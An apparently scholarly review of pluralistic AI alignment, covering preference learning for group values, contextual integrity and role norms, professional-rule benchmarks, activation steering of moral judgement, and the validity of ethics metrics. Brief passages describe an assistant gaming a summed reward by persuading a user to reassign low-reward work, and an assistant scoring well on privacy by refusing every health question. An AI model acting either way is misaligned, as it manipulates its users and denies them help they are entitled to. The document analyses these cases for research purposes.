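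### From choices to behaviour

An AI system that acts on a group's values has to learn what to do as well as what the group values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks with many steps. In one simulation, firefighters balance professional caution against saving lives whatever the risk. In another, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

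Simulated people compare two sequences of actions, once for each value and once overall. The algorithm uses these comparisons to learn a reward for each value, a set of weights for each group, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that suits those weights. As the policies improve, the algorithm collects comparisons of the new behaviour, so that it is not limited to opinions about the examples it started with.

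The follow-up questions made a large difference. In the firefighter task, the new method reproduced 96.8% of people's overall preferences, compared with 91.5% for the earlier method, which asked no follow-up questions. The difference in reward was much larger. In the worst case, the earlier method's policies fell about 46.7 points of reward short of the best available one, while the new method's fell short by 0.17. A reward model can therefore predict choices fairly well and still lead to very poor behaviour. An existing algorithm that asked follow-up questions but didn't look for groups reproduced 92.2% of preferences, with a shortfall of only 1.24 points.

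In the car task, the new method reproduced 90.8% of preferences and the existing algorithm 89.0%, so looking for groups helped less. Both simulations were also favourable tests, because the simulated people had fixed weights and a shared understanding of each value.

A third study shows that even perfect predictions of behaviour don't always reveal someone's values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. They simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared to different degrees about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time).

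The algorithm learned to choose the same routes as the drivers, but it sometimes got the weights they gave to different values wrong. One type of driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm's estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights lead to the same routes. Someone reading the estimates would wrongly conclude that these drivers cared about the environment. If the city opened a fast road on which cars used a lot of fuel, the two sets of weights could favour different routes.

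### What pluralistic models cost

The most obvious drawback is the amount of data needed. Each simulated firefighter supplied 300 comparisons for training before the follow-up questions began, whereas participants in the food-charity project made 40 to 50 choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer questions, and that their method needs more data from a new person than methods based on a user summary such as z. Grouping people reduces the data needed from each person, because members of a group can share what the model has learned, but it makes each person's representation less exact.

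Sharing data within a group also encourages stereotyping. The OpinionQA test rewards this because it counts only the group's most common answer as correct. If 55% of a group choose one answer, a model that gives that answer for every member gets full marks but misrepresents the other 45%. Kim and colleagues warn that value profiles may give a skewed picture of demographic groups.

Their steering experiments suggest one way this could happen. When a prompt combined five values at different strengths, the value with the strongest positive setting largely determined the reply. A prompt that asked for strong universalism and some conformity could even reduce conformity. A group that holds both values would then seem more one-sided than it is. Pluralists can argue that users could correct their own profiles, but users can do this only if they can see and understand them, which is a reason to prefer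 readable weights to a list of unexplained numbers.

Steerable models may also be less safe, because a model that can adopt a group's values can adopt harmful ones. Kim and colleagues asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to express values at four levels, from strong rejection to strong support. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted substantially in both directions, including away from benevolence. Phi-4 and Claude 4 barely moved away from benevolence even under the strongest instruction, but they were also harder to steer in general. The experiment measured which values the replies expressed, not whether they could help anyone do harm. A developer could fix some values for everyone and let groups differ on the rest, much as Umbrello and van de Poel separate the values a design must respect from those it should promote. This would reduce the danger but also narrow the range of views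 the model could represent.

Somebody still has to choose the jury, the number of groups or the weights, so a critic could say that pluralistic models only move the designer's power elsewhere. Supporters can answer that someone made these choices under majority voting too, and that outsiders can challenge six seats on a jury more easily than an unrecorded mix of annotators.

This answer is weaker for choices made before the groups are formed. In the Swiss study, the researchers chose and defined the three values, and every group had to use the same definitions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may disagree about what a value means. A traveller for whom comfort meant a quiet carriage would still have been placed in one of the three groups, and nobody could have detected the misunderstanding from the weights.

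## Tying norms to situations and roles

A woman with epilepsy tells her doctor about her seizures but doesn't tell her employer. The difference is in who is listening, in what role, and on what terms. A profile of her or her community can't explain it, because her values and the groups she belongs to are the same in both conversations. If much of what people find acceptable depends on context in this way, designers need to attach norms to settings and roles, because dividing people into finer groups won't capture that dependence.

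### One diagnosis, two recipients

Helen Nissenbaum, who analysed bias in computer systems with Friedman, later developed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy along these lines. She describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "only with consent". A flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting, and changing a single parameter can violate those norms.

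| Parameter | The patient tells her doctor | The clinic tells her employer | The patient tells her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient | Clinic | Patient |
| Recipient | Doctor | Manager | Manager |
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Diagnosis of epilepsy | Diagnosis of epilepsy | Diagnosis of epilepsy |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, for treatment | Without her consent | By her own choice, to arrange safer shifts |
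| Usual judgement | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

The manager receives the same diagnosis in the last two columns, so a rule that employers must never know it would also be wrong. If the manager required her to disclose it to keep her job, only the condition of transmission would change, and many people would object again.

Suppose 96% of raters would let an office assistant program pass an employee's diagnosis to the doctor, and 4% would let it pass the diagnosis to the employer without consent. If raters judge equal numbers of both cases and the model receives only the diagnosis, it learns a pooled rate of (0.96 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.5. That rate suggests that raters are evenly divided, although nearly all of them agree about each case. Training a separate model for each community would not help if every community holds the same two norms, because each model would also learn 0.5.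 A model that also receives the recipient as an input can learn 0.96 and 0.04, which reduces its average logarithmic loss from 0.69 to 0.17.

A chatbot's reward model takes the user's message as input, so it can learn the difference when the user says who will read the reply, but users often leave this out.

### Roles, preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies already train chatbots on role norms without describing it that way. A rater comparing two replies usually answers a narrow question, such as which one follows the instructions better, rather than which one would improve the rater's own life. The rater is therefore judging how good each reply is as a reply of that kind. Such judgements can be a sensible guide within one setting, but there is little reason to expect them to carry over to another.

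They propose that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person who has to live with them, and refuses to harm others on request. Such standards can help in cases where preferences give a bad answer. The manager may sincerely want to know about the epilepsy, and a pool of raters with enough managers might agree, but the office assistant would still owe the employee confidentiality.

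*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of where such standards come from. It defines a behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Norms can be explicit, like laws and proverbs, or implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise an implicit norm when they see it but can't state it as a single rule. What is appropriate between friends also depends on their history, such as who paid for dinner last time.

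Leibo and colleagues also have a political reason for preferring appropriateness to a shared objective. In their view, societies function even when their members want different things, because they have ways of settling conflicts. Looking for one objective that everybody would endorse on reflection may therefore end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

Leibo and colleagues recall a problem from 2016, in which a cleaning robot had to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. At the time, researchers expected to have to write such implicit norms into a reward function. A language model has already learned them from human text, so a designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues think the model is more likely to fail by departing from its assigned role, as happens when a user jailbreaks it.

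*From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design* recommends that designers start from norms instead of values. Researchers learn about values mainly by asking people, but they can watch people follow or break a norm. Values are also a poor way to group people by culture. The paper cites a finding that the values of mainland Chinese, Hong Kong Chinese and Singaporean Chinese people are closer to those of people in Zimbabwe, Israel and Malaysia, respectively, than to one another's. Brazil and Singapore are both classed as collectivist, but Singapore enforces many norms strictly, while Brazil enforces fewer and does so more loosely. Designers who start from norms would rely less on interviews and more on building prototypes early and observing people using them in their intended settings.

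This is good advice, though VSD's empirical investigations already allow for it, as the trials of the cookie sidebar showed. The paper also endorses Manders-Huits's criticism that VSD provides no way to tell which values deserve support, but the same criticism applies to norms. The fact that people punish some behaviour doesn't show that it deserves punishment. The paper replies that all norm systems address the same human problem of large-scale cooperation, but a caste system can also keep people cooperating.

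In *Putting Values in Context*, Saket (2021) argues that VSD should keep values but pay more attention to how people interpret them. Two societies may both value autonomy, but a social network may need a different design to support it where information isn't freely available. The societies may also rank the same values differently. Saket denies that this is cultural relativism, since he thinks moral principles are universal and only their interpretation, priority and realisation vary. However, his working definition equates context with culture, which makes it less fine-grained than contextual integrity, since the doctor and the manager may well share a culture.

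### How a system can hold a situational norm

One method is to store each norm together with its conditions. *NormBank* (Ziems and colleagues, 2023) does this with SCENE, a scheme that organises features of a situation, such as the setting and people's roles and attributes, into a hierarchy. Its norms are defeasible, meaning that a further fact can overturn the conclusion. An employee may generally keep her epilepsy to herself. If she drives a school bus, most people would expect her to tell someone, but that expectation lapses if she has since moved to a desk job. A single score would average these cases together, whereas storing the conditions preserves the exception and the fact that triggers it.

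There are too many possible cases to write down a norm for each. Just ten senders, ten recipients, ten subjects, twenty types of information and ten conditions of transmission give 200,000 combinations. A model trained on stored norms therefore has to infer the missing cases. Human evaluators judged that models trained on *NormBank* could do this reliably. Its developers had no data on how quickly the stored norms would go out of date.

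Another method is to give the model a description of the setting and role as an extra input. The reward becomes R(s, c), where s is the state and c is the context. A user could set c by choosing a mode, or a developer could set it by describing the role in the system's instructions. The same joke can then score highly in a tool for comedy writers and badly in customer service. Developers could also train a separate reward model for each value and let c determine the weights, so that thoroughness counts more in a legal memo than in a text message.

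Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a danger if the system plans across contexts. Over T steps, its total reward is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

so it gains by spending more time in contexts where rewards come easily. Suppose the office assistant earns 1 point an hour for booking rooms and 0.4 for handling medical absences. Ten hours of medical absences would earn it 4 points. If it instead spent two hours, earning nothing, on persuading the user to give that work to someone else, and then booked rooms for eight hours, it would earn 8.

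They suggest that the system rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and treat different sequences as incomparable. It would then do each job as well as it could without preferring one job to another. They concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. A system that finishes one bounded task and stops has no such incentive, so this simpler method may be enough for many products.

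A store or a conditioned reward can omit the reason a norm exists. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that systems use "thick" models of value, which are structured representations that separate values from other influences on choice and connect them to reasons. A ranking of options can't do this, because someone who puts career before relationships produces the same ranking whether from ambition or from social pressure. Plain text such as "be helpful" also falls short, because it allows almost any reading. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot could interpret helpfulness as giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

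One of their examples represents a value by what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, had a language model interview Americans about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When asked to reflect, they said they would pay attention to whether she could consult trusted, more experienced mentors, and whether the reply connected the choice to her faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one such value to another in that situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network of values linked by comparisons tied to particular situations.

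In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That much agreement is striking for a question about abortion. But the method only produces the graph, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot trained on it would give the girl better answers.

Such a representation records the reason for a choice, which helps with cases nobody has judged. If confidentiality exists so that patients can speak frankly to their doctors, a system has some basis for deciding whether a clinic may send a patient's diagnosis to a new fitness app. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

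### Four professions and three values

In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether language models change how they apply a value when the professional rule changes, and apply it consistently when the rule stays the same. They collected 24 documents on professional standards in medicine, law, finance and national security, and extracted what each field requires of honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. For example, a doctor may in exceptional cases withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer owes honesty first to the court and then to the client.

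Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and several older Llama models, answered 107 scenarios ten times each. Three language models judged whether the recommended action matched the professional rule, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial or hedged answer and 0 otherwise. The average score was 95.9%, and medical confidentiality was the lowest-scoring combination at 90.6%.

The models did less well at justifying their answers. On average, only 46.1% of the answers appealed to the right professional rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so most often (76.9%) and Gemma 2 27B least often (25.6%). Another 42.1% appealed to a general principle. This matters even when the model does the right thing, because general principles usually lead to the same action as the professional rule in ordinary cases. A high score for doing the right thing therefore doesn't show that the model would notice when they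 differ. However, what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

In a second experiment with 144 scenarios, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the rule the same but varied how much was at stake, whether the text named the profession, and whether the model decided or only advised. The stakes made a much larger difference than the other two features, which made a difference of about one percentage point each.

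| Share of appropriate answers | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| All models and scenarios | 83.4% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, medical honesty | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, medical confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |

In the two medical examples, the models disclosed more as the consequences grew more serious. This made them better at telling patients the truth but worse at keeping secrets. Ten of the twelve models protected medical confidentiality less well at high stakes, although the scenarios stayed below the threshold at which professional rules permit disclosure. The woman with epilepsy would have reason to worry about an assistant that reveals serious complaints, even if it keeps minor ones private.

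Critics of context-sensitive norms worry about this kind of inconsistency, and the experiment partly supports their concern. It also suggests checking for inconsistency by testing separately whether behaviour changes with the rule and whether it stays the same when the rule is unchanged.

The experiment has several limitations. If it used all eight combinations of the three features, its 144 scenarios came from only 18 basic situations, and a result for one value in one profession rests on one or two of them. The three judges were also among the twelve models tested, though they weren't shown which model had written each answer. In one part of the national-security scenarios, the panel's overall scores showed a gap of 78.3 points but one judge's scores showed none, so Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat that gap as illustrative only. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios.

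### Family ties, suffering and a dial

Professional rules at least provide a reference answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, looked at dilemmas that have none. Each offers a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it, for example killing a gang leader to save hostages. Starting from 302 dilemmas, they wrote variations that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options, and measured

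shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original).

Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. Models that kept the rule firmly in the original version shifted about as much as the others.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, answers shifted most when the victims were close to the respondent (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3). Most models, by contrast, reacted most strongly to explicit benefits. Agreement on the original dilemmas also did little to predict agreement on the shifts. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B gave the same answer as the survey's respondents on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. A company that checks its model against human opinion only on fixed scenarios could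 miss how closely the model's shifts match people's.

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control the sensitivity. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, h. They subtracted the list for the original dilemma from the list for its variation and averaged the differences over about 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those where the model had shifted more towards breaking the rule. The result, s, is roughly the direction in which that kind of context moves the model. During use, they replaced h with

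h + α × s,

rescaled to its original length. A positive α made the model more sensitive to the context and a negative one made it less so. On 32 dilemmas held back for testing, moving α between −5 and 5 strengthened the shifts or pushed them to zero and beyond, at a cost of one to three points on general benchmarks. They tried this only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

They imagine turning sensitivity down for a legal assistant and up for a personal one. That would suit tools with a single job, but one setting of α for family ties applies to every request, while a person's obligations to relatives vary with the role. A father may put his own child first when he packs lunches, but not when he marks exams. A person or another part of the system would have to set α for each role, which brings back the problem of recognising the role.

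The experiment also had no control for morally irrelevant changes. Part of the shift may come simply from adding words to the prompt.

### False descriptions and unjust norms

The models in *ContextAdapt* inferred the profession from the facts of the case almost as well as they read it from a label, which partly answers the worry that systems can't recognise settings. But the researchers wrote those scenarios to be clear and honest. A manager who wants the diagnosis could tell the assistant that he is the company doctor, and a system that follows role norms faithfully would be easier to deceive than one that refused everybody.

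Contextual integrity offers some help here, because its conditions for sharing information can include proof of identity. The assistant might release medical records only to an account that the clinic has verified, whatever the user claims. For less sensitive matters, asking the user is usually enough. Ignoring the setting also causes mistakes. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that rigidly apply a rule against slurs and ban members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur.

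A norm can fit its setting and still be unjust. In some workplaces, everyone may take it for granted that managers ask young women whether they plan to have children. A collection of norms based on observation would record the question as normal. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that oppressive norms can shape what people want.

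Nissenbaum presumes in favor of established norms, but critics can overturn that presumption by showing that a different practice would better serve the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate the standards for each kind of system and justify them to everyone affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This process might give some people a veto. For instance, copyright holders could refuse to allow a chatbot that can reproduce their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Where negotiation is impractical, the standards could be those that people would agree to if they did negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on one scale for ranking every outcome.

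The question about children would probably fail this test, since the women who have to answer it could reasonably object. I think the replies rebut the charge of endorsing whatever people happen to do, but they do so by bringing in a standard from outside the setting.

 Hypothetical agreement also leaves designers to guess what other people would accept, and they can easily guess in their own favour.

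### Principles that need interpreting

Even when a norm is just and fits the setting, someone has to apply it. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that a general principle rarely settles a concrete case alone. Razeghi builds on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the comparisons in preference data into three kinds: those where the stated principles all favour the same reply, those where they conflict, and those where none of them decides the matter. The last two kinds make up a large part of the data, and annotators sometimes disagree even where the principles agree.

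The annotators then have much of the power to decide which principle takes priority, and a label of only "better" or "worse" doesn't record how they decided. If they regularly put helpfulness above privacy, the model learns that priority, even if the company's published principles don't rank the two. Writing separate principles for each setting reduces conflicts but doesn't eliminate them. For example, a clinic's assistant may still have to weigh a patient's confidentiality against the safety of the children on the school bus she drives.

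Razeghi also thinks that developers can miss these judgements if they test a model only on replies written in advance. A deployed model can apply a principle by asking a question, refusing, or answering in part. He bounds the resulting error using total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distributions of the model's own replies and the test replies are 0.3 apart, and each reply either passes or fails, a model with a measured failure rate of 5% could have a true rate as high as 35%. *ContextAdapt* avoids this problem by letting models write their own answers, but Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas allow only two actions.

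Since interpretation is unavoidable, Razeghi wants it to be traceable, as it is when a judge gives reasons for a decision. Annotators or the system would record which principle they put first and why, so that others could criticise the choice or follow it in later cases. For the woman with epilepsy, the record might state that the assistant withheld her diagnosis because it couldn't verify the recipient's role. The record would contain her diagnosis, or enough to guess it, so it would need its own norm about who may read it.

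## Whether a value can be turned into a metric

A record of reasons like the one Razeghi proposes would let an outsider criticise one decision about one patient. A hospital choosing between two assistants has thousands of decisions to compare, so it will probably ask for a score. Supporters of all five views also need scores to show that a value hierarchy, a workshop with the community, a reward model, a jury or a role norm made any difference.

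Critics argue that measuring a value replaces it with something else. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) objects that researchers often reduce ambiguous, context-dependent phenomena to a single representation. For example, developers could raise an assistant's privacy score by making it refuse every request that mentions health. A hospital that bought the highest-scoring assistant would find that it refused patients' questions about their health.

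### What machine-learning researchers measure now

Researchers already have settled habits about what to measure. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line, covering more than 3,500 sentences. They defined a "value" as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. The 59 values they identified are therefore qualities that researchers praise in research, which may have little to do with what the people affected consider important in life.

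| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalization | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions a need of society | 32% |
| Rigorously connects the research to that need | 4% |
| Mentions possible harms | 2% |
| Mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

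"Performance" consistently meant the average correctness of individual predictions, each with equal weight, and none of the papers discussed other ways of weighting errors. The forum that hides abusive comments would use the same average, which would barely change if its model misjudged every speaker of a minority dialect. "Efficiency" also had a narrow meaning. Only 15% of the papers that valued it valued low resource requirements, and many presented it as a way to run larger models or use more data.

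The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Pairs of annotators checked 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about values. But most of the 75 values they looked for were absent from most papers, which makes agreement easy, and after correction for chance the score was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of values also depends on how researchers group similar ones. Birhane's thesis had counted 67 in highly cited papers from the same conferences and years. Only a much larger error could explain the finding that no paper mentioned justice.

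The sample is now old, and highly cited papers may not be typical. Conferences have since begun to ask for statements of broader impact, though *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) reports that these often fail to address harm. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to detect ten values in a far larger sample of 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. One of the values covered fairness, privacy and ethics, and another covered implications for society. Computer-vision researchers emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty, while researchers in fields such as human-computer interaction were more likely to mention openness. Across the AI-related fields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade.

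Birhane and colleagues had warned against this method because, in their own trials, keyword searches favoured values that are easy to spot. A word list will find "fair", but it may miss a sentence about letting people withdraw their photographs from a dataset. Jiang and colleagues checked their lists against human labels and got F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that express a value with the share of value-expressing sentences that the list flags, and 1 is perfect.) The check used only about 310 sentences, so a value that appears in one sentence in twenty had about 15 examples. Researchers also use abstracts to advertise their work, so more mentions of a value needn't mean that anyone measures it.

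### How the choice of test favours a type of model

Even a comparison of accuracy depends on how much data the models learn from. Suppose that model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70% when they learn from 1,000 patient records, but A reaches 85% and B 95% with a million. A village clinic with 1,000 records should choose A, and a national insurer with a million should choose B. If researchers compare the models only on a million records, they will report that B is better, which is wrong for the clinic.

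Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that this happened with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning generally needs more data and computing power than competing methods. Many researchers adopted it because of its success in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which drew on a database that grew to 14 million images. They also began to test models more often with large datasets and powerful computers, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Companies then built chips and software for it, which gave it a further advantage in later comparisons.

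Dotan and Milli conclude that such tests work against privacy and environmental sustainability and favour the centralization of power, since few organisations can afford the computers. Deep learning's later success at so many tasks surely shows, as its defenders could argue, that the tests picked out something real about accuracy. But that success doesn't help a clinic that can't collect a million records and whose patients might object if it tried.

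A model can also score well for the wrong reason. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes networks that classify scans as cancerous from non-medical information accidentally left in the image. Their accuracy on such scans doesn't measure their ability to recognise cancer.

### Two measures of fairness that disagree

Whether a metric represents a value is a question of construct validity, social scientists' term for how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought the idea into the debate about algorithms. Researchers cannot directly observe socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so they infer these "constructs" from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. Fairness has to be inferred in the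 same way.

Suppose a life insurer uses a model to accept or refuse applications, and an auditor compares two towns. An applicant is low-risk if the insurer would not lose money on the policy.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Low-risk applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Low-risk applicants accepted | 48 | 24 |
| High-risk applicants accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Share of low-risk applicants accepted | 80% | 80% |
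| Share of all applicants accepted | 56% | 38% |

An auditor who compares low-risk applicants finds no difference between the towns. One who compares all applicants finds a gap of 18 percentage points. Both have counted correctly. If the model accepts a share h of low-risk applicants and a share k of high-risk applicants in both towns, and the low-risk shares of the two towns are a and b, then

gap = [h × a + k × (1 − a)] − [h × b + k × (1 − b)] = (h − k) × (a − b).

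Here the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18. It disappears only if the towns have equal shares of low-risk people or if the model accepts high-risk applicants as often as low-risk ones, which would make the model useless to the insurer.

Suppose people in Town B are at higher risk because a smelter polluted their air. Someone who thinks insurance should reflect each person's risk will prefer the comparison of low-risk applicants. Someone who thinks people shouldn't pay for harm others did to them will prefer the comparison of all applicants. They disagree about what fairness is, so an auditor who reports either number as "the fairness score" has taken a side.

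Jacobs and Wallach offer several tests of validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to language models that judge other models' output. The 18-point gap does poorly on some of them. A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the concept, but the gap leaves out the premiums people pay and anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal. It lacks convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same concept. Its discriminant validity is also doubtful, because it partly reflects pollution. The auditor could test predictive validity by checking whether the gap predicts how many families in each town end up without cover. A measure has hypothesis validity if it supports what people already have good reason to believe, for example that the gap narrows if the insurer stops using postcodes.

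The measure of the gap also has to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result. With 100 applicants from each town, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 32 points, so next month's audit could give a very different figure.

Validity comes in degrees and depends on context, which weakens the objection that every measurement replaces the value. An auditor who reported both rates, the premiums and the confidence interval would give a better picture of fairness than one who reported 80% twice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation. The firefighter simulation showed why this is risky, because a method that predicted people's preferences well could still produce very poor policies.

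### The argument that nobody can benchmark ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, and the metric needs correct answers to compare with the model's.

They first criticize the use of moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge. A utilitarian would act in both cases, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push. Philosophers invented such cases to bring out tensions between theories and intuitions, so the cases have no right answer by design. Researchers could instead score a model by its agreement with the public, for instance with players of the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a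 self-driving car should spare. But that would measure agreement with what the players say, and what people say they would do doesn't establish what a car ought to do.

This seems right about dilemmas, but a benchmark can use easier questions. Hendrycks and colleagues left disputed scenarios out of ETHICS for this reason. Hardly anyone would defend a model's advice to keep the cash from a lost wallet, for example. Such a test catches gross failures but doesn't measure how models handle hard cases, where two models with perfect scores may differ most. Dilemmas are also useful, provided nobody treats one answer as correct. Sauter and Schirmer used them to measure how much context changes a model's answers.

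The next premise comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Anyone who scores a system as more or less ethical assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Moral realists accept that these facts exist. Emotivists think that moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, and error theorists think that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni say only that researchers aren't entitled to assume realism, without trying to settle whether it is true. This shows that ethics benchmarks rest on a disputed assumption, but not that they are impossible.

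A test can also do without moral facts if it has an agreed standard. Teachers can mark a grammar test even though no fact of nature makes a sentence ungrammatical. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi similarly scored models against the written rules of four professions. LaCroix and Luccioni could object that this measures obedience to a code, which may itself be wrong. It does measure obedience, so an accurate report would call the result "compliance with the profession's rules".

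Their last argument is meant to hold even if there are moral facts. A system in the real world can encounter an endless variety of situations, and the rare ones will be missing from any dataset. A chess program that encounters an unfamiliar position loses a game at worst, but an automated car or medical assistant may hurt someone.

The same is true of driving tests and surgical exams, which still tell people something. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate p is, with 95% confidence, small enough that

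(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05,

which means that p is at most about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the model could still fail 0.3% of the time. For an assistant that holds a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the conversations, and people who write tests tend to overlook unusual cases. So the argument is a good reason to distrust a perfect score, especially where rare failures are serious, but it doesn't make scoring impossible.

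LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers stop asking whether a model is ethical and instead state that model M aligns with values V in context C. They think values are plainly relative, so anyone who mentions them has to say whose they are. Moral realists, and followers of Scheler in particular, would deny that values are relative, so talking about values instead of ethics doesn't avoid the metaethical dispute. It does improve the reports, because readers can dispute specific claims. A patient who is told that a clinic's assistant is "90% ethical" has nothing specific to dispute. If the clinic says instead that the assistant followed its confidentiality rules in 90% of cases written by its nurses, the patient can object that no patient wrote any of the cases.

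The drawback is that a high score no longer implies that the model behaves well. If V were the values of a racist landlord, a model that faithfully reflected them would get a perfect score for alignment. Jacobs and Huldtgren objected to VSD on the same grounds.

### Assessments that go beyond numbers

An evaluator can also accept that some parts of a value cannot be expressed as a number. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges eleven values in a circle, following psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

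| One side | The opposite side |
|---|---|
| Conservation: privacy, security, performance | Openness: transparency, explainability |
| Universalism: public interest, fairness, non-discrimination | Individual empowerment: contestability, human control, human agency |

A team picks the values that matter for its project, breaks each into criteria, and looks for signs that the system meets them. A sign can be a measurable indicator such as an error rate, a practice such as disguising personal details, or a document that tells people how the system treats them. Yurrita and colleagues list no numerical signs for privacy, whose criteria are consent, data protection, control over how the data are used, and the rights to correct, erase and see one's own data.

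Their example is also a life-insurance model. An imaginary team wants to explain the model's decisions while keeping applicants' medical data private. Some explanation methods compare an applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical histories. The circle puts explainability and privacy on opposite sides, so the team can see the conflict before choosing a method. The team then brings in people with different interests to negotiate how much of each value to give up, and presents the evidence in a form each of them can understand.

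The circle doesn't show every conflict. Privacy and performance are on the same side of it, although disguising patients' details can make a model less accurate. Documents can mislead as easily as numbers. For example, an insurer can have a signed consent form from someone who didn't understand it. Because the team is imaginary, the example can't show that the framework would improve a real product.

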